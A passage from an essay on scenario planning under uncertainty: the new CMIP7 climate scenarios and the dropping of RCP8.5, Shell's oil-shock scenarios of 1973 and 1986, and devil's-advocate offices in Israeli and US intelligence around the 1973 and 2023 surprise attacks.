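| Medium | Policies frozen as of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then deep cuts | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
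| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Late cuts, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | As close to 1.5°C as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The top scenario, High, has half the cumulative emissions of its predecessor and 1.4°C less warming. It would have been a mid-range scenario in CMIP6. The highest scenarios of the three previous generations all gave between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming, so this is the first time in four generations that the top has come down. Full climate model runs, which began in 2026, may give somewhat different temperatures.

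The ranges in the last column matter as much as the medians, because the High and Medium medians differ by 0.4°C while the Medium range spans 1.7°C. A world that kept its present policies and warmed to near the top of the Medium range would end up hotter than one that abandoned them and warmed to the High median.

### Two tails

A scenario sets how much people emit, but the resulting temperature also depends on two uncertain steps. Forests, soils and oceans absorb part of the carbon dioxide, and may absorb less as they warm, while wetlands may release more methane. The gases that remain in the air then warm the planet by an amount that depends on its sensitivity. Extreme warming can therefore come from the emissions tail, in which people emit far more than expected, or from the climate-response tail, in which emissions cause more warming than expected. Dropping SSP5-8.5 removes part of the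 emissions tail.

In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024), Sarofim, Smith and colleagues ran each of 10,000 emissions projections, built from experts' judgements about population, growth and technology, through 1,001 versions of the climate model FaIR. In 2100, emissions exceeded those of SSP5-8.5 in 0.03% of the projections. Forcing exceeded 8.5 W/m² more often, in 0.5% of the runs, because the runs included uncertainty about carbon and methane. The share of runs above 8.5 W/m² rose to about 7% by 2150 and 20% by 2300.

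These figures are shaky. The 0.03% is three projections out of 10,000, and Sarofim and colleagues advise scepticism about the extremes of the expert distribution. FaIR also omits the carbon that thawing permafrost would release, which would raise the forcing figures. The gap between the two probabilities is more reliable than either one, because adding an independent uncertainty generally widens a distribution's tails.

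Unlike van Vuuren and colleagues, Sarofim's team set a threshold, treating a high-end scenario as relevant to policy if its probability was at least 1%. They accepted that others might choose a different threshold. By their rule, 8.5 W/m² is relevant for 2150 but not for 2100. They recommended that CMIP7 keep such a scenario, partly because a single very hot run passes through every lower temperature on its way up, so an impact modeller who can do only one run learns the most from it.

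Van Vuuren and colleagues did not follow that advice, but their design provides some of the same benefits. In earlier rounds every climate model received the same concentrations of carbon dioxide, which hid differences between models in how much the land and oceans absorb. Most CMIP7 runs start from emissions instead, so those differences will show up in the temperatures. The runs also continue to 2150, so researchers will still be able to study very hot worlds, mostly after 2100. By 2150, on Hausfather's figures, the High scenario has about a 60% chance of passing 4°C and a 20% chance of passing 5°C.

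The World Climate Research Programme, which oversees CMIP, states in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Even if a planner were certain that the world would follow the Medium scenario, there would be a 3% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150. For the water authority with the dam, a 1% chance of disaster was enough to justify its most expensive plan.

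### How much of the drop is progress?

Field and McNutt credited climate policy with making RCP8.5 unlikely, while critics said the world had never been heading there. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster tried to work out how much of the change each explanation accounts for. The old top scenario is about 1.7°C hotter than the current-policy path, which is the Medium scenario rather than High. If the world had been on course for RCP8.5, policy and technology would deserve credit for the full 1.7°C difference.

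Nobody knows where the world was heading, so Hausfather and colleagues used the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's database, about 3.5°C in 2100. Subtracting the 2.8°C that they then had for Medium leaves 0.7°C of progress. The other 1.0°C comes from having measured against an extreme case. (The final Medium is 2.9°C, which would shift the split by about a tenth of a degree.)

That average is only a reasonable guess, but two outside estimates support it. Before the Paris Agreement, the International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C of warming and the Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6°C. The Tracker's estimate for existing policies has since fallen to 2.6°C, which suggests a degree of progress. Hausfather and colleagues add that their figure is probably a little low, because the database dates from 2022 and already reflects some of the fall in clean energy prices.

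By this estimate, the critics are right about more than half of the revision and the defenders are right about the rest. The High scenario, at 3.3°C, is now about as warm as an average no-policy scenario from the late 2010s.

### Gold standard science

American conservatives had attacked RCP8.5 well before van Vuuren's paper came out. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 programme for a second Trump term, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using it from "day one". In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). The order describes RCP8.5 as a worst case that rests on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal than anyone can recover, and notes that scientists have warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. This fairly summarises what Hausfather and Peters wrote. A White House fact sheet on the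 order, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), went further and claimed that agencies had used the scenario to justify policies that "hamper the American energy industry".

The order does not ban RCP8.5. Section 4(e) requires federal employees to be open about how likely their scenarios are, which Schneider would have welcomed. It restricts reliance on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" to cases where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". Read literally, the restriction covers only scenarios that are both unlikely and too cautious, and the exception for pertinence is wide enough that a dam inspector could still plan for a dam failure. But the order doesn't define "highly unlikely" or "overly precautionary", and it puts a senior political appointee in each agency in charge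 of enforcement, so a cautious official might find it safer to leave out an unlikely but severe scenario.

On 16 May 2026 Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC did not write the new paper, does not own the scenarios and had made no such admission. They add that a scenario is not a prediction, so it is not wrong just because the future it describes doesn't happen. Hausfather and colleagues found the post ironic, since the administration was rolling back climate policy and keeping coal plants open, which is roughly what the High scenario assumes.

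Schmidt called the controversy "bad faith", because CMIP replaces its scenarios in every round. But he criticized consultants and banks for treating CMIP6 projections as predictions, and adaptation planners for often assuming that one pathway was the most likely outcome. He also complained that the pathways take about a decade to update, which he thinks could happen every year with proper funding.

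### Sea walls

Adaptation planners can lose money by overestimating climate risk as well as by underestimating it. Sarofim and colleagues mention sea walls built higher than the risk justifies and homes abandoned because a forecast was too pessimistic. For such decisions, they suggest that a forcing of 6 W/m², which they give a 25% chance of being exceeded in 2100, might suit better than 8.5. Planners can still use data from an RCP8.5 run. They take the years in which the model passes a given level of warming, such as 3°C, and use a simple model like FaIR to estimate when the world might reach that level and how likely that is.

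The Dutch authorities kept the existing range of their national climate scenarios, which the meteorological institute KNMI publishes, although the upper end of that range comes from SSP5-8.5. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, a report by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), where van Vuuren works, concluded that both ends of the range remain possible and that there is no reason to switch until the next IPCC reports. The agency reasons that if the climate is highly sensitive to emissions, the High scenario could still pass 4°C by 2100, and that by about 2150 High reaches the warming that the old top scenario reached in 2100. Because dykes are built to last, a fifty-year delay does not justify planning for less warming.

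The 2018 guidance on sea-level rise from California's Ocean Protection Council included an extreme scenario called H++, in which Antarctic ice collapses rapidly and the sea at San Francisco rises by about ten feet by 2100. The council gave H++ no probability but advised planners to consider it for long-lived projects that would be hard to adapt and disastrous to lose. The 2024 edition dropped H++, and the highest of its five scenarios reached 6.6 feet by 2100. Federal scientists had removed a similar extreme from their own set in 2022 because newer research made such a fast rise look less plausible.

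H++ mainly described an extreme response of ice to warming, so the evidence about coal had little to do with its removal. The new top scenario still combines high emissions with rapid ice loss, and its sea-level rise passes ten feet before 2150. An engineer who designs to the highest official figure for 2100 would have lowered the planned height of a sea wall by more than three feet between the two editions. An engineer who built a lower wall, with foundations strong enough to raise it later, could have used either edition.

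## Shell's scenarios and the oil shocks of 1973 and 1986

Unlike climate researchers, who drifted into a central scenario, managers at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell started with one because their planning system could produce nothing else. In the early 1970s a small team tried to talk them out of it, and many planners have since copied that team. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, cites a US government report from about 2003 which estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's method.

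### More of the same

In 1965 Shell introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that covered the business from oil well to petrol station. It planned six years ahead, the first in detail and the rest in outline. Wack thought its designers had unconsciously built it for a familiar world of "more of the same". Six years was also short for an oil company. A new facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off, so the plan ended at about the time the facility opened.

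In the same year, Shell assigned one of its veterans, Ted Newland, to think about the future. One of the studies of the year 2000 that followed concluded that the industry could not keep expanding as it had. It also predicted that the oil market, which had long favored buyers, would come to favor sellers, with sudden jumps in price. Shell then asked a dozen of its operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead, and they came to much the same view. They expected spare production capacity to disappear soon and the world to turn to the Middle East for the oil that other regions could not supply. They also expected governments there to keep output from rising enough to meet that demand.

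If that was right, the six-year plans were wrong from the start, because they rested on forecasts that extended past growth. Shell's own specialists had the same difficulty. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, describes a Shell study of January 1971 that could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. (Michael Jefferson became the company's chief economist in January 1974, after the price had passed both figures.)

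Shell adopted scenarios cautiously, starting with an experiment in 1971 while its old system, Unified Planning Machinery, kept running. It extended scenarios to its central offices and largest national companies in 1972, recommended them to the whole group in 1973, and only then phased out the old system.

### Four scenarios and no decision

Wack had already tried the technique at Shell's French subsidiary. The two uncertainties were how much natural gas would be available to compete with oil and whether the government would open up an oil market that favoured French companies. Two possible outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Writing each one up as fully as a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work, and together the four led only to obvious strategies that contradicted each other.

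The first set for Shell as a whole, in 1971, also had four scenarios. Wack's team took Scenario I, the surprise-free one, almost whole from the old planning system. In Scenario II, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel when the Tehran Agreement, a 1971 deal with the oil companies, came up for renegotiation in 1975. That slowed the world economy and weakened demand for oil. In Scenario III, growth was half that of Scenario I, with "me-first" values and protective tariffs. In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power took business from oil.

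The set covered a wide range, and each scenario was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers couldn't use it. Wack didn't blame this on an inability to cope with uncertainty, as planners often do, because these managers regularly chose whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on a well that might be dry. When they judged a well, they had geological theory, surveys, comparisons with similar rock formations and familiar ways of spreading the risk. The scenarios described four possible futures but gave the managers no basis for judging between them.

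Stephen Schneider made a similar complaint about climate scenarios and proposed attaching probabilities to them. Wack wanted to find out how much of the future was actually undetermined.

### Rain on the upper Ganges

Wack used the term *predetermined elements* for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin of the Ganges, the flood will within two days reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas. It will reach Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Planners should separate predetermined elements from uncertainties and give both equal attention.

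To find the predetermined elements in the oil market, his team asked what each government would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so its interest would shift from selling more oil to selling it for a higher price. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income. If it followed the oil companies' logic and pumped 20 million barrels a day by 1985, its government would be left with money losing value to inflation, so it would do better to leave the oil in the ground. The surprise-free scenario might have worked if Indonesia, with its large population and great need of money, had owned the Saudi reserves. But the team found no country with both the oil to meet the expected demand and a reason to produce it.

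On the buyers' side of the market, American oil production had peaked and natural gas production had stopped growing. Japan's economy was growing by 11 or 12% a year and its demand for oil by about 20%.

Governments were already behaving as this analysis implied. In *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, a special issue edited by Bösch and Graf (2014), the historian Nuno Luis Madureira describes how Libya cut its output from 3.7 to 2.9 million barrels a day within five months in 1970, after Venezuelan experts advised that fast pumping was damaging its fields. In Kuwait, members of parliament accused the foreign oil interests of overstating the country's reserves, and the government later froze production by law. Most Western analysts attributed these events to bargaining tactics or doubts about the size of reserves.

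### Three miracles

In September 1972 Wack presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, which he thought the most likely, an oil supply crisis arrived around 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with it. In the B family the world had enough oil. The planners did not believe the B scenarios, but wrote them to show managers what would have to happen for the future they usually assumed to come true.

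B1 required ten years of low economic growth, although a boom was starting and no government would accept the unemployment. Wack admitted that B2, in which the world muddled through, was an artificial construct. B3, the "three miracles" scenario, did the most to undermine the surprise-free outlook. It supplied all the oil that outlook needed, but only if three conditions were met.

The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves, but all of them had to succeed. (With only three provinces and independent odds, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.) Saudi Arabia also had to supply 24 million barrels a day, nearly three times what it was producing a year later. The second was political, since every producing country had to run down its reserves to suit its customers and save the surplus revenue while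 inflation reduced its value. The third was luck. With no spare capacity anywhere, supply would meet demand only if there was no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand.

Wack's team used the baseline cleverly by making managers look for flaws in their own forecast, which they knew well and had never had to defend. If the team had argued that a crisis was coming, managers would have been inclined to look for flaws in that argument instead.

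Top management decided to adopt scenario planning more widely and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But over the following months, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack was shocked, and compared the effect to water on a stone. He concluded that his real task was to change how managers saw the world.

In 1973 the team made an oil shock its baseline, or "surprise-free", scenario. Wack drew the future as a river, with Shell as a canoeist who could hear rapids around the bend. The team kept the old outlook only in two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not arrive on time. Because the planners could not say when the shock would come, they also ran it before, during and after an ordinary business downturn.

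By 1973 Shell's planners, famous for offering managers several futures, were closer to offering them one. In May they issued a paper that set out a single scenario of trouble in the oil market, which they called "an extreme assumption" but asked governments to take seriously. Wack still varied the date of the crisis and the response to it, but he no longer treated the crisis itself as one option among several. His team had replaced one central scenario with another. That is reasonable when the evidence is good, but it makes the planning depend on whether the "predetermined" part really is predetermined. Nobody had timed an oil shock before, so the planners lacked the kind of knowledge that people who live beside the Ganges have of roughly how fast a flood travels.

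### The pull of the middle

Shell never quite settled how many scenarios to show managers. The early sets had six or seven, and Wack later thought six were far too many. By the mid-1970s three was usual, and Wilkinson and Kupers report that managers were then tempted to take the "middle way" as the best guess. The 1977 set had an obvious middle. In "Carter Miracle", the moral leadership of the American president restored confidence. In "Relapse", inflation rose sharply and conflict in the Middle East shook the economy. "Convalescence", a slow recovery, came between them, and managers could easily have taken it as the one to budget for.

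From 1989 Shell normally published two scenarios, which left no middle one for people to settle on. The organisers of the climate pathways used four for the same reason, but found that people can settle on one end of an even-numbered set just as easily. When there are only two, one can turn into the good future and the other into the bad one. Wilkinson and Kupers point out that managers learn nothing from the good future and would rather not think about the bad one. People may also favour one of the two. Shell's 1989 scenarios were "Global Mercantilism", a world of trade blocs, and "Sustainable World", in which environmental concerns restructured the energy industry. Within weeks, according to Jefferson, Shell's British planners had issued a report that gave more weight to "Sustainable World".

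The evidence that Shell's managers were drawn to the middle scenario comes from their planners' observations. Nobody at Shell ran a trial comparing an office given two scenarios with one given three, although researchers have since tested scenario planning in the laboratory. Still, the planners had to change their scenarios because of what they observed, and their observation agrees with Charles Goodhart's warning about the Bank of England's three scenarios.

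### Was Shell ready in 1973?

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Arab oil ministers cut production and embargoed countries that supported Israel, and within weeks the price of oil rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11. In a brochure marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell claims that the global economy was shocked by the crisis but "Shell wasn't". It credits the scenarios with billions of dollars in gains from refineries and installations that it sold or decided not to replace.

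Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, *The man who saw the future*, supports this up to a point. Kleiner writes that Shell was known in the late 1960s as the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies, and that after the crisis it became one of the industry's two leaders, alongside Exxon, whose success he does not attribute to scenarios. He also thinks Shell often ignored its own warnings and made some extremely costly investments that its scenarios might have prevented.

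The prices are easier to check than the profits.

| Who expected it | Expected price per barrel |
|---|---|
| Shell study, January 1971 | at most $2.75 by 1975 |
| Western governments and public companies, early 1970s | $3 to $4.50 by 1985, in 1971 prices |
| Shell's highest scenario, January 1973 | $6.15 |
| Wack's team and James Akins, as Madureira reports them | $5 by 1975, $7 or $8 by 1985 |

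Kleiner writes that the planners warned of prices as high as $10 a barrel, but the highest price in their January 1973 scenario book was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson, who owns the 1970s scenario books, says he privately gave Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12 before joining the company. Kleiner's higher figure may come from conversations not recorded in the books, or from memory.

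Madureira names three men who came close to anticipating the shock: Wack, Newland and James Akins, who directed the fuels and energy office at the US State Department. They foresaw that prices would rise fast and understood why. But they expected the rise in 1975 or later, and nobody came near to guessing that it would be fourfold. They also underestimated the recession and inflation that followed. They still did far better than the official planners, who expected oil to rise roughly in line with inflation. The average price after the second shock, at the end of the decade, was about $10 in 1971 money, more than double what the planners had allowed for.

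Akins reached much the same conclusion as Wack without using scenarios. He spoke Arabic, knew the region's governments and reasoned from recent history. Scenario planning was therefore not necessary for foreseeing the crisis. Both men asked what the producing countries wanted, but Wack had the attention of Shell's directors, while few people in the State Department or the White House listened to Akins.

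Historians disagree about what caused the 1973 shock, and that affects how much credit the planners deserve. One school stresses the war and the political decisions of Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Some economists argue that the market had been out of balance for years and that long-term contracts had delayed an increase that was coming anyway. Others point to the transfer of oil from companies to governments, which had more reason to conserve it. Wack and Akins gave political events only a small role, so they were partly lucky if the war was essential. If the economists or the conservation school are right, Wack and Akins understood the cause but got the timing wrong.

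It is harder to show that Shell *acted* better than its competitors. Wack's strongest scenarios appeared in 1973, only months before the embargo, and a company can't rebuild a fleet or a chain of refineries in that time. Wack says the events of October persuaded the remaining doubters. Any large benefit must have come mostly from decisions after the shock, when managers in different countries already had a shared vocabulary and an idea of what came next. He adds that Shell gave its national companies more freedom because he expected governments to respond in different ways, and that this helped them adjust faster. That is plausible, but he was describing his own project.

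Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team and found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, despite the company's reputation for having done so in the 1970s. They think that focused scenarios, such as those on a single country or project, improved decisions, but that the global ones helped only indirectly. They cite the historian Keetie Sluyterman, who wrote the volume of Shell's company history that covers these decades, for the view that Shell was perhaps faster than others to notice changes in markets and culture. Wilkinson and Kupers had both worked at Shell, so they had reason to report stronger evidence if they had found it.

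One of the investments most clearly linked to a Shell scenario failed. Scenario IV of 1971 gave nuclear power and coal a large role, and Jefferson says that year's scenario work led to Shell's costly purchase, in 1973, of half of a company with a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear energy. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought Shell out in 1981. Energy prices had risen as the planners expected, but they had underestimated how long nuclear plants take to build.

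The more convincing successes are modest. In the mid-1970s Shell's chemicals division considered a major expansion because orders were recovering. Jefferson persuaded its planners that customers were only refilling their stocks. In 1981 he helped talk the refining side out of another expansion, using a scenario called "Hard Times". Both accounts come from Jefferson himself, but they are specific, and they fit his general verdict that the team was most useful for cooling "ill-founded optimism".

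Jefferson is much more critical of Wack and Newland for the later 1970s. In March 1976 he came to suspect that opponents of the Shah of Iran would overthrow him, and only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. In June 1978 the team's book mentioned a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran as a possible "accident". The Shah fell the following winter, and the price of oil soared again. Shell's brochure lists this second shock among the events that scenarios helped the company to anticipate, but by Jefferson's account Wack and Newland had not taken the danger seriously enough for anyone to prepare. He calls both of them "incorrigible optimists", although they had predicted the first crisis.

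### Oil at $16

Continued high oil prices became the new business-as-usual assumption. Since the early 1970s, Shell had put up to 70% of its available capital into finding and producing oil, and that part had grown from about 30% to about 50% of the business. A fall in the oil price would therefore hurt Shell more than before.

Arie de Geus, who directed planning at Shell, has described how the planners tried to make managers think about a fall in the oil price. In 1984 they wrote a scenario with oil at $15 a barrel, when the market price was $28. Managers replied that they would think about it if the planners first told them when the price would fall, how far, and for how long. They wanted a forecast, which the planners did not have.

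The planners got round this in 1985, according to The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*, by gathering the top managers and telling them to imagine that it was April 1986 and oil had fallen from $30 to $16. They asked the managers what their governments and competitors would do, and what, if anything, they would do themselves. The price was still about $28 and rising, but the managers could answer without agreeing that it would fall.

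The price of oil fell to $10 a barrel by April 1986. The two accounts give figures of $15 and $16, which are compatible if the first comes from the written scenario of 1984 and the second from the session a year later. The exercise got the month right by luck but understated the fall by a third, since the price dropped by $18 rather than $12.

After the discussions, Shell put 150 engineers to work on a cheaper oil platform. De Geus says that when the oil price collapsed, other companies laid off staff and tightened central control, while Shell announced two new North Sea fields and gave its operating companies more room to adapt. No independent study confirms that the exercise caused any of this, and a company with Shell's resources might have designed a cheaper platform anyway. But the project made sense whatever the price did, because a cheaper platform also saves money when oil costs $28.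 Planners call this a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well across many scenarios but may not be the best in any of them.

Others have a claim to the forecast too. Kleiner says Newland stood before the managing directors in 1982 and recited "Humpty Dumpty" to describe the coming break-up of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Jefferson says his planning unit at Shell's European organisation had expected since November 1979 that prices would rise and then fall, and that the central team did not focus on the collapse in time. Wilkinson and Kupers add that top managers largely ignored the decade's scenarios on economic growth and shifts in power. The accounts agree that somebody at Shell had thought of falling prices years before 1986, but they disagree over who deserves the credit and whether enough managers listened.

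Shell used scenarios differently in the two oil cases. In 1973 Wack tried to convince managers that a crisis was inevitable, and he needed to be right. De Geus's planners only needed managers to spend an afternoon working through a future that most of them thought absurd. The second method has a clear advantage when nobody can agree on a disaster's probability, because managers don't have to believe in the scenario, although they can forget an afternoon's work more easily.

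Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, think that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant than the celebrated early ones, affected the company more deeply because senior leaders took more ownership of them. Even then, scenario planning took root only after training, coordination and a redesign of the planning system.

### Whose future?

Shell has since gone back to sets of three. The newest set, *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), keeps the names from *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025). In "Archipelagos", countries put their own security first, and trade and growth suffer. In "Surge", artificial intelligence raises productivity and demand for energy. In "Horizon", the world limits global warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

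Shell presents none of these as central. It calls Archipelagos and Surge *exploratory* because its planners start from plausible assumptions and see where they lead. Horizon is *normative* because the planners start from the temperature goal and work out how the world could meet it. A middle scenario is therefore harder to identify than it was in 1977. Shell's *Four trends set to shape Europe's industrial energy future* says that the 2025 scenarios are neither forecasts nor expressions of the company's strategy or business plan.

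Critics suspect that a company's scenarios also promote the futures it wants. Shell has used its scenarios with outsiders as well as its own managers. In 1972 and 1973 its planners presented them to the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and an oil company might want those governments to worry about OPEC. Wilkinson and Kupers list later uses in speeches, joint ventures, and privileged conversations with governments that own oil and gas. Since 1992 Shell has published shortened versions of its global scenarios after it has had time to profit from the full ones.

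In 2008 Shell also publicly backed one of its scenarios, "Blueprints", in which governments and companies cooperate on cleaner energy, over another, "Scramble", in which each country looks after its own supplies. Shell described this as a departure from its habit of not saying which future would be better for the world. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) had stated that scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences".

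None of this makes the scenarios propaganda. "Sustainable World" described a future of limited growth for Shell's own industry, which an oil company would have little reason to promote. Jefferson rejects criticism of Shell's work on solar power and climate change and points to the company's long record of contact with academics and international bodies. He is hardly a neutral judge, but his harsh criticism of Wack suggests that he isn't simply defending the firm.

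Shell gives no probabilities for its newest scenarios, but a reader can tell that it takes Surge and Archipelagos more seriously as descriptions of what may happen than the future in which the world meets its climate goal. Shell says that its exploratory scenarios cover what it believes "could occur", whereas a note on its earlier net-zero scenario, "Sky 2050", called the assumptions technically possible but "not necessarily plausible". Shell's judgement may be honest, but it is also the one that best suits a company planning to sell more oil and gas. S&P Global's *Shell casts doubt on net zero 2050 commitment* (2026) reports that Shell wants to add a million barrels a day of oil and gas, counted together, by 2030, and that its chief executive, Wael Sawan, says the company cannot be separated "from what the world is doing".

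## Red teams and devil's advocates in Israeli and US intelligence

At Shell, Wack and de Geus had to improvise ways of making managers consider a future they didn't expect. Intelligence services have tried a more formal method, assigning people to disagree. A *devil's advocate* argues against the prevailing view, whatever their own opinion. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. A *red team* is a group that attacks an organisation's plans or assumptions, often by thinking as an enemy would.

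Israel created a permanent devil's advocate after the surprise attack of 1973, and still had one when Hamas surprised it in 2023. The 1973 war also surprised American officials, who argued for years about appointing a devil's advocate of their own. During that time, they had a panel of outside critics challenge the CIA's estimates, and the panel overestimated the Soviet threat.

### "Lower than low"

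Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Until early that morning, Israel's commanders and ministers had not expected a full-scale war. The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, put much of the blame on an assumption known as "the conception", which had two parts: Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. An analyst who accepted both parts could rule out war on either front by looking at Egypt's air force.

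By October the conception was obsolete, because President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had decided on a limited war to seize ground along the Suez Canal. For that he needed anti-aircraft missiles more than long-range bombers.

The Agranat Commission called the Egyptian and Syrian build-up before the 1973 war unprecedented in size and in the direction the troops faced. Nevertheless, Israeli military intelligence decided that the Syrians were deploying defensively and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise, as they had before. On 1 and 3 October, Benjamin Siman Yov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, gave his superior documents on Egypt's preparations for war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack, as Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

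A large exercise and preparations for an invasion look much alike until the attack begins, so more reports of Egyptian troops could not persuade analysts who already thought war very unlikely. They needed evidence they could use to distinguish an exercise from an invasion. The director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Ze'ira, had extra means of collecting it, and the commission criticised him for being too cautious to use them.

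On Friday 5 October Ze'ira's staff began to have doubts, but their summary still rated war a "low probability", and even "lower than low". The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was in London that night to meet a highly placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan gave the attack a 99% chance of going ahead, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind. A call woke the prime minister, Golda Meir, at 3.50 the next morning. At about 4.30 Ze'ira told the army to expect war at six that evening, but it began at two in the afternoon. The army had nine and a half hours for a mobilisation it had planned to carry out in good order.

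American analysts made the same mistake. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023), a history published in the CIA's own journal, reprints a CIA bulletin from the day of the attack. In it, analysts judged that a war made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. They reasoned from what a sensible Arab leader would gain by fighting and did not mention air power. This gives some support to The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, which disputes the commission's emphasis on the conception. The specific theory about air power may have mattered less than a general belief that the Arabs would not start a war they expected to lose.

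The commission's other main finding was that the army had built its defence on Ze'ira's assurance that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Nobody had worked out a detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack. Even if the conception had gone unchallenged, a plan for an attack without warning would have reduced the damage from the error.

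### An office for disagreeing

The commission also found that the research department of military intelligence was the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence. The chief of staff and the cabinet therefore saw a single estimate and had no way of knowing where it was weak. The commission recommended that the prime minister appoint an intelligence adviser. According to Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, the three intelligence services opposed this and made clear that they would isolate any adviser, and the attempts to appoint one soon ended. The army's regional commands, the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, also began to write their own analyses, and these changes lasted.

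Military intelligence also set up a devil's advocate office, often called by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is more likely". Kuperwasser describes how it worked by the 2000s. Experienced officers whom the analysts respected wrote papers arguing against the research division's assessments. Their memos went straight to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers, so a department head could not block them. They also wrote about radical changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely, so the office regularly produced tail scenarios. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with their own department.

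Kuperwasser had run the research division until 2006, so he was praising a system he had helped lead. He concedes that analysts seldom wrote the memos, and suggests this was because the official assessments already included their views. Young analysts might also have kept quiet for the sake of their careers.

A 2023 history of the office by three Israeli specialists is less favourable. According to *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's review of the book for INSS, they say the office exists to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", which wears down its relations with the analysts it criticises. Its few officers cannot read everything that a whole division reads, so analysts can dismiss them as ill-informed. The office also struggles to challenge assessments that are too vague to be wrong. Its influence has depended on how much each director of military intelligence trusted its head.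 Versions of the office in the Mossad and Shin Bet never took hold.

### Jericho Wall

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, sent fighters through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Israeli officials had generally assumed that Hamas did not want a war. It had suffered losses in an eleven-day conflict in May 2021, and they believed it was deterred and more interested in governing Gaza.

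Israeli intelligence had Hamas's attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, an account of testimony to an army review panel, reports that a conceptual version came to light in 2018 and a more detailed one in May 2022. Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a framework for building up forces, describing what Hamas might one day be able to do. Only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out.

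The senior officers had some grounds for their reading. Armies keep many plans they never use, and the Hamas commander who drew this one up, Raad Saad, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to destroy Gaza. His superiors removed him from his post. Israeli intelligence did not know that Hamas had come close to launching the attack at least twice before, in spring 2022 and spring 2023.

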